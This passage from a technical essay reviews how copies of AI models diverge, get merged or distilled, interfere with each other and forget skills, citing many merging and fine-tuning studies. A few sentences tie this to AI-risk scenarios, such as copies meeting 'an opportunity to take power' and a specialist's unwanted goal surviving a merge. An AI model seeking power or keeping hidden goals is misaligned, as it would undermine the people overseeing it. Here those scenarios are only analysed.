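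McCoy and colleagues then tested the models on sentences designed to expose reliance on shortcuts. "The doctor visited the lawyer" does not imply "the lawyer visited the doctor", but a model that only checks whether the words match will say that it does. On pairs like this, the 100 models scored from 0 to 66 per cent, but their scores were fairly consistent in most other categories. The models differed where the training data fit more than one rule, and the ordinary test did not reveal those differences.

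Juneja, Bansal and colleagues (2022) found in *Linear Connectivity Reveals Generalization Strategies* that the split was visible in the weights of the same 100 models. Models that relied on matching words were linearly connected to one another, and so were models that used sentence structure. Barriers separated the two groups, even when the loss was measured on ordinary sentences. To sort models into basins, the researchers used the highest barrier on any part of the line between two models, which also detects humps that a comparison of the end points would miss. They found a similar division in models trained to recognise paraphrases.

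Further training did not generally bring the two groups together. In the paraphrase task, some word-matching models near the boundary drifted towards the other group, but those deeper inside their basin became more firmly separated. Juneja and colleagues concluded that one could sometimes predict a model's final strategy early in training.

This conflicts with the results from image classifiers, where siblings shared one basin. The added output layer may be part of the reason. Each BERT model began with different random weights in that layer, so the copies did not start from exactly the same point. In the lo-fi experiments, averaging matched ordinary training only when fine-tuning added no randomly initialized parameters. Fine-tuning a modern text generator usually adds no such layer, and BERT is tiny by current standards, so barriers may be less common among today's siblings than among these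 100 models.

The variation in behaviour is harder to dismiss. A barrier is evidence of a real difference, and *Proving Linear Mode Connectivity of Neural Networks via Optimal Transport* (2023) cites an earlier proof that two models which cannot be linearly connected must use dissimilar mechanisms. But two copies whose weights average well may still respond differently to a situation that neither met in training. This matters for the accounts of risk in the last section, because an opportunity to take power would be a new kind of situation for every copy. The BERT experiments concern rules for reading sentences, however, and separate evidence is needed on whether a model's values vary in the same way.

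### How often do copies need to synchronise?

Developers can bring copies back together at every step, every few hundred steps, or only after each copy has finished a stage of training.

| Regime | Time between exchanges | Training material | Weights between exchanges |
|---|---|---|---|
| Synchronised training | One step | Shares of one mixture of data | Identical |
| Infrequent averaging | Tens or hundreds of steps | Shares of one mixture of data | Slightly different |
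| Specialisation, then a merge or distillation | A whole stage of training | Different data and rewards for each job | Different until the stage ends |

The best-known method of infrequent averaging is DiLoCo, short for distributed low-communication training, which Douillard and colleagues introduced in 2023. M groups of processors each hold a copy of the model and train it on their own share of the data. After H steps, the system works out how far the copies have moved on average from their last common weights, θ_old:

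Δ = θ_old − (θ₁ + … + θ_M)/M.

DiLoCo then treats Δ as if it were a gradient and takes one step from θ_old. Subtracting Δ from θ_old would give the plain average of the copies' weights. DiLoCo adds momentum, which carries over part of the previous movement, and this works much better than plain averaging. All the copies then continue from the new weights.

*What happens when nanochat meets DiLoCo?* (2025) reports that H is typically in the hundreds, and that extensions of the method had trained models of up to 10 billion weights with as little as one five-hundredth of the usual communication. *AutoLoCo* (2026) varies the interval during training, which cut communication by a further 27 per cent in pretraining and 24.6 per cent in fine-tuning without harming performance.

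In newer versions of DiLoCo, there is no moment when all copies become identical. In *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (2026), a team at Google DeepMind and Google Research divided the model into 24 fragments and synchronised one at each step, so each fragment was synchronised once every 24 steps. The eight copies never waited for one another, and a copy that fell behind could catch up later. After training on a trillion tokens, a 5-billion-weight model averaged 69.8 per cent on text tests, compared with 70.1 per cent for ordinary synchronised training, and the two were also about level on images. *Factored Gossip DiLoCo* (2026) goes further by only keeping the disagreement between copies small, whereas ordinary DiLoCo resets it to zero at each exchange.

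These results support the commenter in the 2024 debate who said that copies could work from slightly outdated weights. They also blur the difference between identical copies and siblings, since the copies in such a run are, strictly speaking, siblings for most of it. Hinton's description of agents that pool what they learn still fits these copies well. Unlike specialists, they all learn from the same mixture of material and receive frequent corrections towards a common set of weights.

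### What developers do with specialists

Some developers now train copies of a model as specialists and merge them before release. *Command A* (2025) describes how Cohere did this twice for a model with 111 billion weights. Cohere first trained the base model to follow instructions. It then used examples to fine-tune six copies of that model as experts, covering code, mathematics, safety, languages, long documents and answering from retrieved sources. It merged the six into one model, trained six new experts from that model by reinforcement learning, and merged those too. A final round of training improved the merged model's writing style.

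Cohere had several reasons to train the experts separately. Automatic checks can score code and mathematics, while safety and multilingual writing rely on comparisons between pairs of answers, so each expert could be trained with the method that suited it. Teams could work in parallel, and Cohere could later adjust the balance of skills by changing how much weight each expert received in the merge. The second group of experts again started from the same weights, so any distance between the first group's weights did not carry over.

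One of the six copies was a safety expert, so safe behaviour was partly a speciality. It was trained most intensively in that copy, which was then merged with the other five, and how safely the final model behaved presumably depended on the mixture. Such copies are not simply one agent with six sets of skills, which is what Hubinger's view of fine-tuning would suggest they are.

DeepSeek uses distillation instead. For *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the company trained a specialist for each domain, first on examples and then by reinforcement learning with rewards specific to that domain. The next stage for its previous model, V3.2, had been reinforcement learning on mixed tasks. For V4, DeepSeek replaced that stage entirely with on-policy distillation, in which the student model writes its own answers and is trained to match a teacher's probabilities for each token in them. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical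 Report* (2024) describes a simpler arrangement, in which DeepSeek distilled the reasoning ability of a model from its R1 series into V3.

Merging and distillation put different limits on how far specialists can drift. Merging is quick and needs no further training, but it works only while the experts' weights remain compatible. Distillation takes more compute because a student has to be trained, but the student learns from the teachers' outputs, so the models don't need to be in the same basin or even share a base. A developer who plans to distil can let specialists train for as long as they keep improving and still combine them later, even if they are no longer linearly connected.

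### How long do specialised copies stay apart?

Companies that work this way use specialists for only one stage of post-training. The public then uses a single model that runs as many identical copies. Cohere's code expert and safety expert had little opportunity to act in the world side by side. If a specialist acquired an unwanted goal, the more immediate concern would be whether the goal survived merging or distillation, since every copy of the resulting model could then have it.

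Other companies that fine-tune a released base for their own customers, such as Cursor, Harvey and Intercom, have commercial reasons to keep the results to themselves. Even if two of them started from the same open-weight base and their models could be averaged without a barrier, neither would have an obvious reason to give the other its weights, so the models stay separate for as long as they are in service. When a better base comes out, each company can fine-tune it and retire its old model. The new models then have a recent common starting point, but this does not combine what the old ones had learned.

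## When do the skills of merged copies interfere?

Cohere made its Command A model by merging six specialists into one. A developer who wants to do the same has to decide how to combine the weights, and the simplest way is task arithmetic, which Ilharco and colleagues introduced along with the task vector. It adds a weighted sum of the copies' task vectors to the base:

θ_merged = θ_base + λ₁τ₁ + … + λₙτₙ.

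Each coefficient λ sets how much of one copy's training goes into the merge. If all n coefficients are 1/n, the merge is the plain average of the copies. Developers usually try several values and keep whichever scores best on held-out data. Ilharco and colleagues did this with CLIP on eight image-classification tasks. Sums of two task vectors kept 98.9 per cent of the specialist copies' accuracy on average. The best sum of all eight kept 91.2 per cent, though other merges have lost far more.

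### When does adding task vectors cost nothing?

Siblings start from one base, so the sum of their task vectors usually still gives a working network. Each skill survives intact only under a stricter condition, which Ortiz-Jimenez, Favero and Frossard (2023), in *Task Arithmetic in the Tangent Space*, call weight disentanglement. Let Dₜ be the set of inputs that belong to task t. For every input x in Dₜ, a disentangled model satisfies

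f(x; θ_base + λ₁τ₁ + … + λₙτₙ) = f(x; θ_base + λₜτₜ),

and on inputs that belong to none of the tasks, it gives the same output as the base. In other words, each task vector changes behaviour only on its own inputs.

The definition assumes that no input belongs to two tasks. Photographs of cars and photographs of house numbers meet this assumption, but programming and law don't always. A question about a software licence belongs to both, and the coding copy and the legal copy may have learned different answers to it.

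Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues measured how far a model falls short of the condition by counting how often a merge of two copies disagreed with each specialist on that specialist's own inputs. With CLIP, disagreement was rare when the coefficients were small and rose once they went above 1. Networks with random weights did not meet the condition at all, so pretraining seems to produce it.

A model with just two weights, x and y, shows what goes wrong when a vector does affect another task's inputs. Let the loss on task A be

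L_A(x, y) = ½[(x − 1)² + hy²],

where h sets how much task A depends on y. The base is at (0, 0), where the loss is 0.5. Copy A trains on task A and learns x = 1, which brings the loss down to 0. Copy B trains on some other task and learns y = 1. Adding both task vectors to the base gives (1, 1), where task A's loss is h/2.

If h is 0, the merge does not increase the loss on task A. If h is 1, the loss returns to its base value of 0.5, so the merged model loses everything copy A gained. If h is 4, the loss is 2, so the merged model is worse at task A than the base model. The two task vectors, (1, 0) and (0, 1), are at right angles in all three cases, so we can't tell from the angle between them which case applies.

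Smaller coefficients limit the damage. With the same λ for both copies, task A's loss is ½[(1 − λ)² + hλ²], which is lowest at λ = 1/(1 + h). When h = 1, the best λ is ½ and the loss is 0.25, so the merge keeps half of copy A's gain. But small coefficients also weaken each skill, even when the other copies do task A no harm (h = 0). If a developer averages n such copies, x = 1/n, and the average keeps only 75 per cent of copy A's gain with two copies, 56 per cent with three and 44 per cent with four.

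Researchers often use "interference" for any skill that a merge loses. Here it means only the part of a merged model's behaviour that the separate effects of the task vectors do not predict. The example has no interference in this sense, even at h = 1. Copy A's vector alone lowers the loss by 0.5 and copy B's alone raises it by 0.5, so the merge leaves the loss unchanged, as those two effects predict. The copies do interfere if the loss is ½(x + y − 1)² instead. Either vector alone then lowers the loss from 0.5 to 0, but the two together overshoot and return it to 0.5.

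### What do the merging methods remove?

Most improvements on task arithmetic discard or reshape part of each task vector before adding it. In *TIES-Merging*, Yadav, Tam and colleagues (2023) removed small changes and changes in the opposite direction to the majority. They had found that a copy performed about as well with only the largest 20 per cent of its changes, and that copies often moved the same weight in opposite directions. These conflicts occurred even between two copies and became more common as the number of copies rose to 11.

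TIES first resets each copy's small changes to zero. For every weight, it then adds up the remaining positive and negative changes separately and picks the sign with the larger total. Finally, it averages only the changes with that sign. Suppose three copies changed a weight by +0.6, −0.2 and +0.01, and the last change is small enough to reset. The positive total is larger, so TIES discards the second copy's −0.2 and the merged change is +0.6, whereas a plain average would have been about +0.14.

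*Language Models are Super Mario* (2023) introduced DARE, which drops a random fraction p of the changes in each task vector and multiplies the rest by 1/(1 − p), so that the expected size of each change stays the same. If p is 0.9 and two copies have changed the same weight, both changes survive only 1 per cent of the time, so collisions become rare. Adding DARE to five other merging methods had an average effect that ranged from a loss of 0.03 per cent to a gain of 0.84 per cent. *EMR-Merging* (2024) reports that DARE can help with two or three models but generally fails with eight, where conflicts are much harder to avoid.

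A third group of methods treats the change to each weight matrix as a whole. Singular value decomposition writes this change as

Δ = σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ + σ₂u₂v₂ᵀ + …,

with the strongest terms first. Each term responds to one pattern in the layer's input, vᵢ, and adds one pattern, uᵢ, to its output with strength σᵢ. Two copies can disturb each other if their strongest terms use overlapping patterns, and *When Model Merging Rivals Joint Multi-Task Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that such overlap can be substantial even when the task vectors as a whole are nearly at right angles. Task singular vector merging, or TSV-M, keeps the strongest terms from each copy and adjusts them so that different copies' patterns no longer overlap.

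In *No Task Left Behind*, Marczak, Magistri and colleagues (2025) studied a different problem, in which a few strong directions dominate the sum of several image classifiers' task vectors. Tasks that resembled one another, such as reading digits and reading house numbers, shared those directions and did well in the merge, while tasks with little in common with the rest, such as recognising textures or car models, did poorly. How well a copy's skill survived correlated strongly (0.88) with the share of the copy's change that lay within the merge's main directions, but had no clear relation to the angle between the copy's task vector and the merged one.

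Their method therefore gives every direction in the sum the same strength. A fuller version, Iso-CTS, also replaces the weakest shared directions with ones that matter to individual tasks. Dropping weak directions without adding task-specific ones can remove an expert from the merge almost entirely. *Model Merging Does Not Require Uniform LoRA Ranks* (2026) reports a merge of three language-model experts that kept only the strongest directions. One expert accounted for 93 per cent of what remained and another for 1 per cent.

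Copies can also be trained so that they merge better. Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues fine-tuned a linear approximation of CLIP, in which the output changes in exact proportion to changes in the weights. Task arithmetic on eight such copies of a small CLIP model reached 76.5 per cent accuracy, compared with 71.4 per cent for ordinary copies. However, Sommariva, Morandi and colleagues (2026) report in *Distilling Linearized Behavior into Non-Linear Fine-Tuning for Effective Task Arithmetic* that the approximation doubles the computation in training and in use, and may limit what a copy can learn. They instead train an ordinary copy to imitate the internal activity of a linearized one, which takes more computation in training but leaves the finished copy as fast as any other.

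### How much do merges lose as more copies join?

The most complete comparisons of merges with different numbers of copies come from image classifiers. Marczak and colleagues merged copies of a large CLIP model, each fine-tuned on one task, and measured average accuracy across those tasks.

| Average accuracy (%) | 8 tasks | 14 tasks | 20 tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 64.7 | 68.2 | 65.2 |
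| Plain average | 79.6 | 76.7 | 71.6 |
| Task arithmetic | 84.9 | 79.4 | 74.0 |
| TIES | 86.9 | 79.5 | 75.7 |
| TSV-M | 93.0 | 89.2 | 87.7 |
| Iso-CTS | 94.7 | 91.0 | 90.1 |
| Separate specialists | 95.8 | 94.3 | 94.7 |

With 20 tasks, task arithmetic falls 20.7 points short of the specialists and Iso-CTS only 4.6. Iso-CTS falls further behind on a smaller CLIP model, where it scored 78.1 per cent on the 20 tasks, 13.2 points below the specialists. More recent methods have not closed this gap for small models. In *Model Merging as Probabilistic Inference in Fine-Tuning Parameter Space*, Bui, Le Van and colleagues (2026) merged seven copies of the same small model and reached 84.2 per cent, while the specialists averaged 95.0. With 13 copies, the merged model scored 78.0 per cent and the specialists averaged 93.2.

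TIES and DARE have performed less well in recent tests than in early ones. On eight tasks with another large CLIP model, *CrossMean* (2026) reports 83.3 per cent for both plain task arithmetic and DARE, and 83.7 per cent for TIES. *Souper-Model* (2025) found that both TIES and DARE severely reduced language models' ability to use tools, and that a simple average of well-chosen models was more reliable.

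It is fairer to compare a merged model with a single model trained on all the tasks than with a set of specialists, because the merged and jointly trained models both have to fit every task into one set of weights. *HR-Merge* (2026) makes this comparison for eight tasks, using published figures for the jointly trained model. On the large CLIP model, the specialists averaged about 94 per cent, the joint model 93.5 and the merge 92.6, so a good part of the merge's shortfall comes from sharing weights, which also lowers the joint model's score. On the small CLIP model, the joint model scored 88.9 and the merge 85.2, so merging itself accounted for most of the loss.

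Image classifiers are a convenient test because each task has its own pictures and labels. Language models are closer to the company's three copies, but for a long time there was little evidence about merging them. *What Matters for Model Merging at Scale?* (2024) noted that earlier studies mostly merged two or three models and rarely used models with more than 7 billion weights.

The newer results on language are mixed. Bui and colleagues merged a chat model, a mathematics model and a coding model, all made from Llama 2 7B. Their merge solved 62 per cent of a set of school mathematics problems, compared with 58 per cent for the mathematics model and 46 per cent for a merge of the same three models by plain task arithmetic. A merge can therefore beat a specialist at the specialist's own task, but the test did not cover coding or chat.

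*Can One Adapted Model Do It All?* (2026) studied customer-support tasks, which are closer to ordinary business use. Merged specialists did not perform as well as one model trained on all the tasks, and adding a fourth specialist to a merge of three did not raise the average score. *Signature-Guided Capacity Occupancy for Dense Expert Merging* (2026) compared merges with the best expert in each of five domains. The merges were 12.13 points worse on average, and restoring selected parts of the experts' task vectors cut the gap to 5.77 points.

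*Altair-Nidhogg (2026)* gives the clearest figures for small numbers of copies. Averaging specialists made from one text-classifying model preserved 75 per cent of their gains with two copies, 61 per cent with three and 52 per cent with four. In the two-weight example, dilution alone gave 75, 56 and 44 per cent. The two sets of figures measure different things, so their similarity proves little, but dilution could cause a decline of this size without any conflict between the copies.

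A merged model can improve as experts are added and still perform well below the separate specialists. *Model Merging Scaling Laws in Large Language Models* (2025) finds that the merged model's average loss falls towards a floor, with the remaining gap shrinking roughly in proportion to 1/(k + b), where k is the number of experts and b is a constant. Most of the improvement comes with the first five or six experts. This improvement is measured against merges of fewer experts, not against the separate specialists.

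An average score can also hide what a merge has lost, because a merged model could gain ten new correct answers and lose ten old ones with no change in its score. A customer who depended on the old ones would notice. *Learning Not To Interfere* (2026) measures these losses by taking only the questions that a specialist answered correctly and counting how many the merged model also gets right.

### Why does longer training make merging harder?

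How long each copy has trained sometimes matters more than the number of copies. *Are we Merging the Right Models?* (2026) averaged language models specialized in mathematics, code, instruction following and several languages, using versions saved at different stages of training. Plain averages worked best when the specialists had trained for only a quarter to three quarters of the time that was best for their own performance. When the specialists had trained for five times their own optimum, the averages scored 14 to 23 points lower, and up to 45 points lower in a single domain.

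In the earlier comparison of synchronised and separate training, combining the copies after a single step lost nothing. *Model Merging* (2026) builds on this result and attributes interference to the further steps each copy takes alone. During these steps, the copy's task vector drifts away from the direction joint training would have followed, and it drifts faster where the loss is more sharply curved.

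Developers can take advantage of this by merging early. *MobileLLM-Pro Technical Report* (2025) trained four specialist branches of a small language model for a few hundred steps at a low learning rate, then averaged them. The averaged model did better than the best of the four on most tests. These branches had barely diverged, though, and a copy trained on case law for weeks would be harder to merge.

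At the other extreme, a merge can ruin the model. *Predicting and Repairing Merge Collapse in Large Language Models* (2026) reports cases where naive averaging destroyed a language model's abilities and others where it did no harm. The paper's score for each merge passed a threshold only in the destructive cases. In one set of experiments, the score grew roughly with the square root of the number of tokens the specialists had trained on.

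*A Systematic Study of In-the-Wild Model Merging for Large Language Models* (2025) tested merging on independently published models. It found that task arithmetic and TIES stayed very close to the base model and brought small gains in general ability, while methods that moved the weights much further caused forgetting.

### How does interference depend on the prompt?

All these results are test scores, which do not separate interference in the strict sense from dilution or from harm that one copy would do by itself. Zhu, Li and Cai (2026), in *When Do Task Vectors Interfere?*, set out to measure strict interference directly. They made LoRA copies of Qwen2.5 models with 0.5, 1.5 and 7 billion weights for mathematics, code, general instructions and safe responses, and later added summarisation and translation. They trained each copy on 3,000 examples and repeated the training with three random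 seeds.

For a pair of task vectors, they built merged models

θ(α, β) = θ_base + ατ_a + βτ_b,

with α and β each taking the values 0, 0.2, 0.4 and so on up to 1.2. That makes a grid of 49 models. Along two edges of the grid, one coefficient is zero and only one copy's training is present. The 36 points inside mix both.

The edges supply a prediction for the inside. A language model gives every possible next token a score, called a logit, and then turns the scores into probabilities. Write ℓ(α, β) for the logits that the model at (α, β) gives after some prompt. If the two vectors acted independently, the logits of the merge would be

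ℓ_add = ℓ(α, 0) + ℓ(0, β) − ℓ(0, 0).

Adding logits means multiplying probabilities. Suppose the base gives a token a probability of 10 per cent, the coding model 20 per cent and the safety model 5 per cent. The coding model doubles the base probability and the safety model halves it, so the prediction for the merge is 10 per cent, before rescaling all the probabilities to sum to 1. This prediction uses each copy's actual behaviour at each coefficient, so if a copy's effect grows unevenly as its own coefficient increases, that does not count as interference.

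Zhu and colleagues compared the prediction with the real merge using the Jensen–Shannon divergence (JSD), a measure of how different two probability distributions are. It is 0 when they are identical and reaches its maximum when they have no outcome in common. Their interaction ratio is

R = mean JSD(merge, prediction) / mean JSD(merge, base),

where both means run over the 36 inner points and 60 prompts of one kind. The ratio expresses the unpredicted part of the merge's behaviour relative to its whole departure from the base. They also rescaled the task vectors to equal length, because a copy that has hardly moved would otherwise look harmless.

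Whether code and safety interfered more than code and mathematics depended on the type of prompt. On programming prompts, the 1.5-billion-weight model had a ratio of 8.5 per cent for code plus safety and 2.5 per cent for code plus mathematics, a difference of 6.0 points. On mathematics prompts, the same merged models differed by 0.1 points.

The difference on programming prompts persisted when Zhu and colleagues changed the set-up. It was 9.5 points in the 7-billion-weight model, 4.4 in a 0.5-billion-weight model with full fine-tuning, and 4.9 in Llama 3.1 8B, a model from another family. In the 7-billion-weight model, there was a difference of 2.0 points even on mathematics prompts, so greater size did not make the copies more compatible.

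Before training the summarisation and translation copies, the researchers predicted which new pairs would interfere more. All eight main comparisons came out as predicted when averaged over prompt types. Because the pairs shared copies, this design could not have produced a p-value below 0.083, so the result is encouraging but not conclusive. The averages also hid large differences between prompt types. The safety and translation pair had a ratio of 38.7 per cent on summarisation prompts and 3.8 per cent on mathematics prompts.

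Zhu and colleagues' most useful finding for anyone testing a merge is that the format of the prompt can change how much two merges differ in score. The copies had trained on examples in an instruction template called Alpaca. On a public set of plain programming prompts, the merge of code and safety scored 6.9 points higher than the merge of code and mathematics. When the same prompts were put inside the Alpaca template, the difference shrank to 0.3 points. Zhu and colleagues expected it to shrink with ChatML too, a chat template the copies had never trained on, but the difference was 12.5 points.

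The companion study *Reading the Gate, Not the Interference* (Zhu, 2026) explains why the training template has this effect. Both copies learned to respond to the template, so inside it they move the model's output much further from the base model's. The denominator of the ratio grew about thirteenfold, so the unpredicted part in the numerator became small by comparison, although it did not shrink. This holds for merges of two copies, but with six task vectors under the same template, the ratio rose from 0.003 to 0.82, and the template no longer hid the unpredicted part.

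These results do not establish that the code-and-safety merge writes worse programs. The main measurements cover only the first token of a reply. When Zhu, Li and Cai ran the merged models' programs on two standard sets of problems, the differences between the pairs were 4.1 and −0.1 points, and the uncertainty ranges for both included zero. They did not test whether the merges refused harmful requests, which is more a matter of values than skill.

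In the companion study, Zhu took merges whose programming scores had collapsed and removed the entire unpredicted part from their internal activity, but the scores did not recover. The damage came from what each task vector did separately, as in the two-weight example, where copy B harmed task A with or without copy A's contribution. A developer who wants to rescue a failed merge may therefore learn little from measuring interference in the strict sense, and more from checking what each specialist has lost by itself.

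### Can a developer add any fine-tune to every copy?

The 2024 post on compute overhang claimed that developers could apply any fine-tune to every member of a population of copies. For identical copies this is trivially true, since adding the same task vector to the same weights gives the same result each time. For siblings it is a much stronger claim. If the company adds the coding copy's task vector to its legal copy, it gets

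θ_legal + τ_code = θ_base + τ_legal + τ_code,

which is a merge of two specialists with both coefficients at 1. The addition is always possible, but whether the result can still do both jobs is exactly what merging experiments test. The problem also accumulates. A legal copy that receives ten such updates is a merge of 11 task vectors, and smaller coefficients would protect its legal skill only by diluting each update.

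On this evidence, a developer can probably share a short fine-tune among a few siblings of a large model with little loss of skill. As siblings train for longer or grow in number, simply adding their weight changes together loses more of each one's skills. Better merging methods recover much of the loss in image classifiers, but the results for language models are less consistent. Testing can also miss interference. For example, a company that tests its updated legal copy only in its training template could miss problems that appear when customers write in another form.

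Sibling models can share skills without adding task vectors. If the company keeps its LoRA adapters separate, every instance can load the coding adapter for a programming question and the legal adapter for a contract, although a question that needs both skills remains a problem. The company can also train one model on all the data, which the customer-support study recommends over merging several specialists, or distil the specialists, as DeepSeek does. These methods take more computation, storage or data than addition. So interference makes pooling skills slower and more expensive, but doesn't prevent it.

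### Does a failed merge show that two copies cannot cooperate?

A merge requires one set of weights to do two jobs, but copies that cooperate keep their own weights and exchange text, files or finished work. The coding copy can write a billing system and the legal copy can check it against the customer's contract, even if a model with their averaged weights could do neither. Gan and Isola's 50 altered models improved their answers by voting, without being merged.

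Two copies can merge poorly even when they are similar. As an extreme case for comparison, Zhu, Li and Cai combined the coding copy with a random change to the weights, which carries no skill. The two combined almost perfectly, with a ratio of 0.5 per cent or less. Two coding copies that had trained on the same task with different seeds had an average ratio of 9.3 per cent on programming prompts, higher than the ratio for code plus safety. Part of the reason is that adding two similar task vectors moves the model about twice as far in one direction, as in the example where the sum overshoots. A high ratio is therefore not good evidence that two copies are very different or would work badly together.

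A successful merge is equally weak evidence that copies would cooperate. If a company trained two copies for legal work, one to negotiate for buyers and the other for sellers, their task vectors might add without loss of skill because each affects different prompts. The copies would still be opponents in every sale.

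## What does a copy forget as it specialises?

When a merge fails, much of the damage can come from each specialist's earlier training. That training can make a specialist lose abilities its base model had, even if nobody merges it, which researchers call catastrophic forgetting. This matters for the idea of a collective because the copies start out identical, and they no longer all share an ability once one of them forgets it.

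### Why does learning one task damage another?

A network does not keep programming in one set of weights and contract law in another. Many weights serve both. If ∇L is the gradient of a loss and η is the step size, a small training step on code changes the legal loss by about

−η ∇L_legal · ∇L_code.

Learning to code also improves the legal answers if the two gradients point in broadly the same direction. If they point in opposite directions, the legal answers get worse, and no later step corrects the decline because the training data contains no legal questions.

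Sometimes the base model's weights already minimise its loss on legal questions. The gradient of that loss is then zero, so the harm from fine-tuning depends on curvature. If Δ is the total change in the weights and H describes how sharply the legal loss curves in each direction, the loss rises by about ½ΔᵀHΔ. A copy can therefore keep its legal skill after a large change in a flat direction, but lose it after a small change in a sharply curved one.

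*A Quantitative Characterization of Forgetting in Post-Training* (2026) solves a simple case exactly. In it, a model mixes an old behaviour with a new one. When the model trains only on examples of the new behaviour, the single best solution gives the old behaviour a weight of zero. The model could represent both perfectly, but the training does not reward it for keeping the old one. Adding some old examples to the training data prevents this loss.

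### Is the knowledge gone or only out of reach?

A copy that stops answering correctly may still store the knowledge it needs. Zheng, Cai and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Spurious Forgetting in Continual Learning of Language Models*. They taught a model invented biographies of 100,000 people, trained it to answer questions about them, and then trained it on 20,000 new people. Within 150 steps, its accuracy on the original people fell from nearly 100 per cent to about 10 per cent.

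The researchers then retrained the model briefly on questions about half of the original people and tested it on the other half. Accuracy returned to nearly 100 per cent, which this retraining could not have achieved if the model had lost the facts. Even at the end of training on the new people, the same procedure recovered about 96 per cent. Zheng and colleagues call this spurious forgetting. In their view, the model had mostly lost the ability to apply its knowledge to the task.

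Palit, Draye and colleagues explain in *When Forgetting is not Catastrophic* (2026) how new training can hide old facts. They split the possible answers, such as cities and employers, into two halves. A model learned facts about two groups of people, with group A's answers all drawn from one half and group B's from the other. It then trained on new people whose answers all came from B's half. Recall of the facts about A collapsed, partly recovered although none of those facts reappeared in training, and then slowly declined.

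In their simplified version of the model, the input for each fact is a vector

kᵢ = √α μ + √(1 − α) eᵢ,

where μ is common to all facts, eᵢ is specific to one fact, and α sets how much the facts share. Questions about people's home towns, for example, all have similar wording. Training on the new facts moves the internal state for every old fact at a rate of about −αδ, where δ is the average error gradient on the new facts. All the old states move together, towards the answers in B's half. The model can still rank the right city first among A's cities, but a city from B's half now beats it.

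Once the model has learned the new facts one by one, the common shift interferes with them too, and training reverses much of it. Smaller changes that affect individual facts keep accumulating, and these do erase knowledge. When Palit and colleagues subtracted the common shift from a trained model's outputs, the collapse disappeared and only the slow decline remained.

They found a similar collapse in OLMo 2 1B, a language model pretrained on ordinary text. The model's recall of old facts recovered when the new facts were arbitrary, but not when they concerned real products, whose names give clues to their makers. Even with real products, most of the old facts were still in the model, because removing the strongest direction from each weight matrix's change brought them back. Removing a random direction of the same size had no effect. These results come from only one fairly small model.

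Published specialist models show something similar. *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale* (Harmon, Hochlehnert and colleagues, 2025) reports that a coding model asked who was president of the United States might answer and then continue into code that contained further answers. Showing the model a few worked examples first reduced the problem. A sibling model or a customer who asks the question without examples would still have trouble using what the model knows.

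### Does reinforcement learning forget less?

The legal copy's training on examples is called supervised fine-tuning (SFT). The coding copy's reinforcement learning is "on-policy", meaning that the model trains on text it writes itself. In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) compared how much models forget under the two methods. They trained Qwen 2.5 3B-Instruct on mathematics, science questions or using software tools, and a 7-billion-weight robot model on picking up a can. They tried dozens of training settings for each method and compared the best trade-offs they found between learning the new task and keeping old abilities.

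With RL, scores on unrelated tests stayed almost unchanged as the model improved at its new task. With SFT, improvement came at a substantial cost to old abilities, especially in mathematics. The best predictor of the cost was the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the base and the fine-tuned model, averaged over prompts from the new task:

KL(π₀‖π) = Σ π₀(y) log[π₀(y)/π(y)].

Here π₀(y) and π(y) are the probabilities that the base and the fine-tuned model give to an answer y, and the sum runs over all possible answers. The divergence is zero if the two models behave identically on the new task. Developers can measure it without data from old tasks, which is useful when they have no list of everything the base model could do.

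Shenfeld and colleagues tested the rule most thoroughly on a small network that classified pictures of clothing and also judged whether handwritten digits were odd or even. They trained it further on the digits alone and measured how much it forgot about clothing. A curve based on KL divergence accounted for 96 per cent of the variation in forgetting. The total size of the weight changes accounted for 34 per cent, and measures of change in internal activity accounted for 52 to 55 per cent. In the language models, KL divergence accounted for 71 per cent.

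An invented example shows why RL tends to stay close to the base. Suppose the base answers a question wrongly half the time, correctly in its own words 40 per cent of the time, and correctly in a lawyer's wording 10 per cent of the time. Rewarding every correct answer equally can raise the two kinds of correct answer to 80 and 20 per cent. SFT on the lawyer's wording pushes the share of answers in that wording towards 100 per cent. The divergence from the new model to the base is log 2, or 0.69, after RL and log 10, or 2.30, after SFT. Shenfeld and colleagues proved that, under certain conditions, RL with right-or-wrong rewards finds the fully correct solution closest to the base by this measure.

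RL reduces forgetting only by keeping the model close to its base. When Shenfeld and colleagues trained the digit network with SFT on labels chosen to keep it as close as possible to its base, it forgot even less than it did with RL. Their results also qualify the finding by Mukherjee and colleagues that RL leaves most weights unchanged. In Shenfeld and colleagues' experiments, this happened because a low-precision number format rounded small changes away. At higher precision, RL produced equally good models whose updates were no longer sparse.

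A later study, *Mechanistic origins of catastrophic forgetting* (Rojas Nunez, Sawant and colleagues, 2026), complicates the comparison. It used the same language model and a similar science task. RL preserved 72.5 per cent of the attention heads (components that route information between words) in the base model's circuit for the task, compared with 59.0 per cent for SFT. The RL model also kept more of its old abilities, even though its KL divergence was larger. However, the RL training started from the SFT model, and the researchers measured divergence on old tasks, so the study did not directly test Shenfeld and colleagues' rule.

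*RL Forgets! Towards Continual Policy Optimization* (Luo, Wang and colleagues, 2026) poses a more serious challenge. Luo and colleagues suspected that earlier tests had used material on which the models already did well, so they trained Qwen3-VL-4B, which handles images and text, on five recent tasks in succession. With the best standard RL method, accuracy averaged 70.1 per cent just after training on each task and 55.9 per cent at the end of the sequence. With SFT, it fell from 62.8 to 40.3 per cent. RL therefore forgot less than SFT, but still lost 14.2 percentage points. Luo and colleagues argue that divergence on the new task reliably predicts forgetting only when the old tasks resemble the new one.

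*On-Policy or Off-Policy Learning?* (Piskorz, Berthon and van der Schaar, September 2026) separated the effect of the training text's source from other differences between RL and SFT. Small student models learned from larger teachers, using text written by either the student or the teacher. The source of the text had little effect on forgetting, but the learning rate, which sets the size of each training step, had a large effect. Average scores on seven unrelated tests changed by at most 1.3 percentage points at the lower rate and fell by 11.2 to 14.0 points at a rate five times higher. These experiments used distillation, so they do not show that RL and SFT cause equal forgetting, but they are evidence against the idea that training on its own text is enough to protect a model from forgetting.

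Forgetting also depends on the match between a model and its training examples. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026) reports that examples written by a Qwen model caused much broader forgetting in a Gemma model than in another Qwen model. Harmon and colleagues found similar forgetting after SFT and RL, but they compared published reasoning models rather than running matched experiments.

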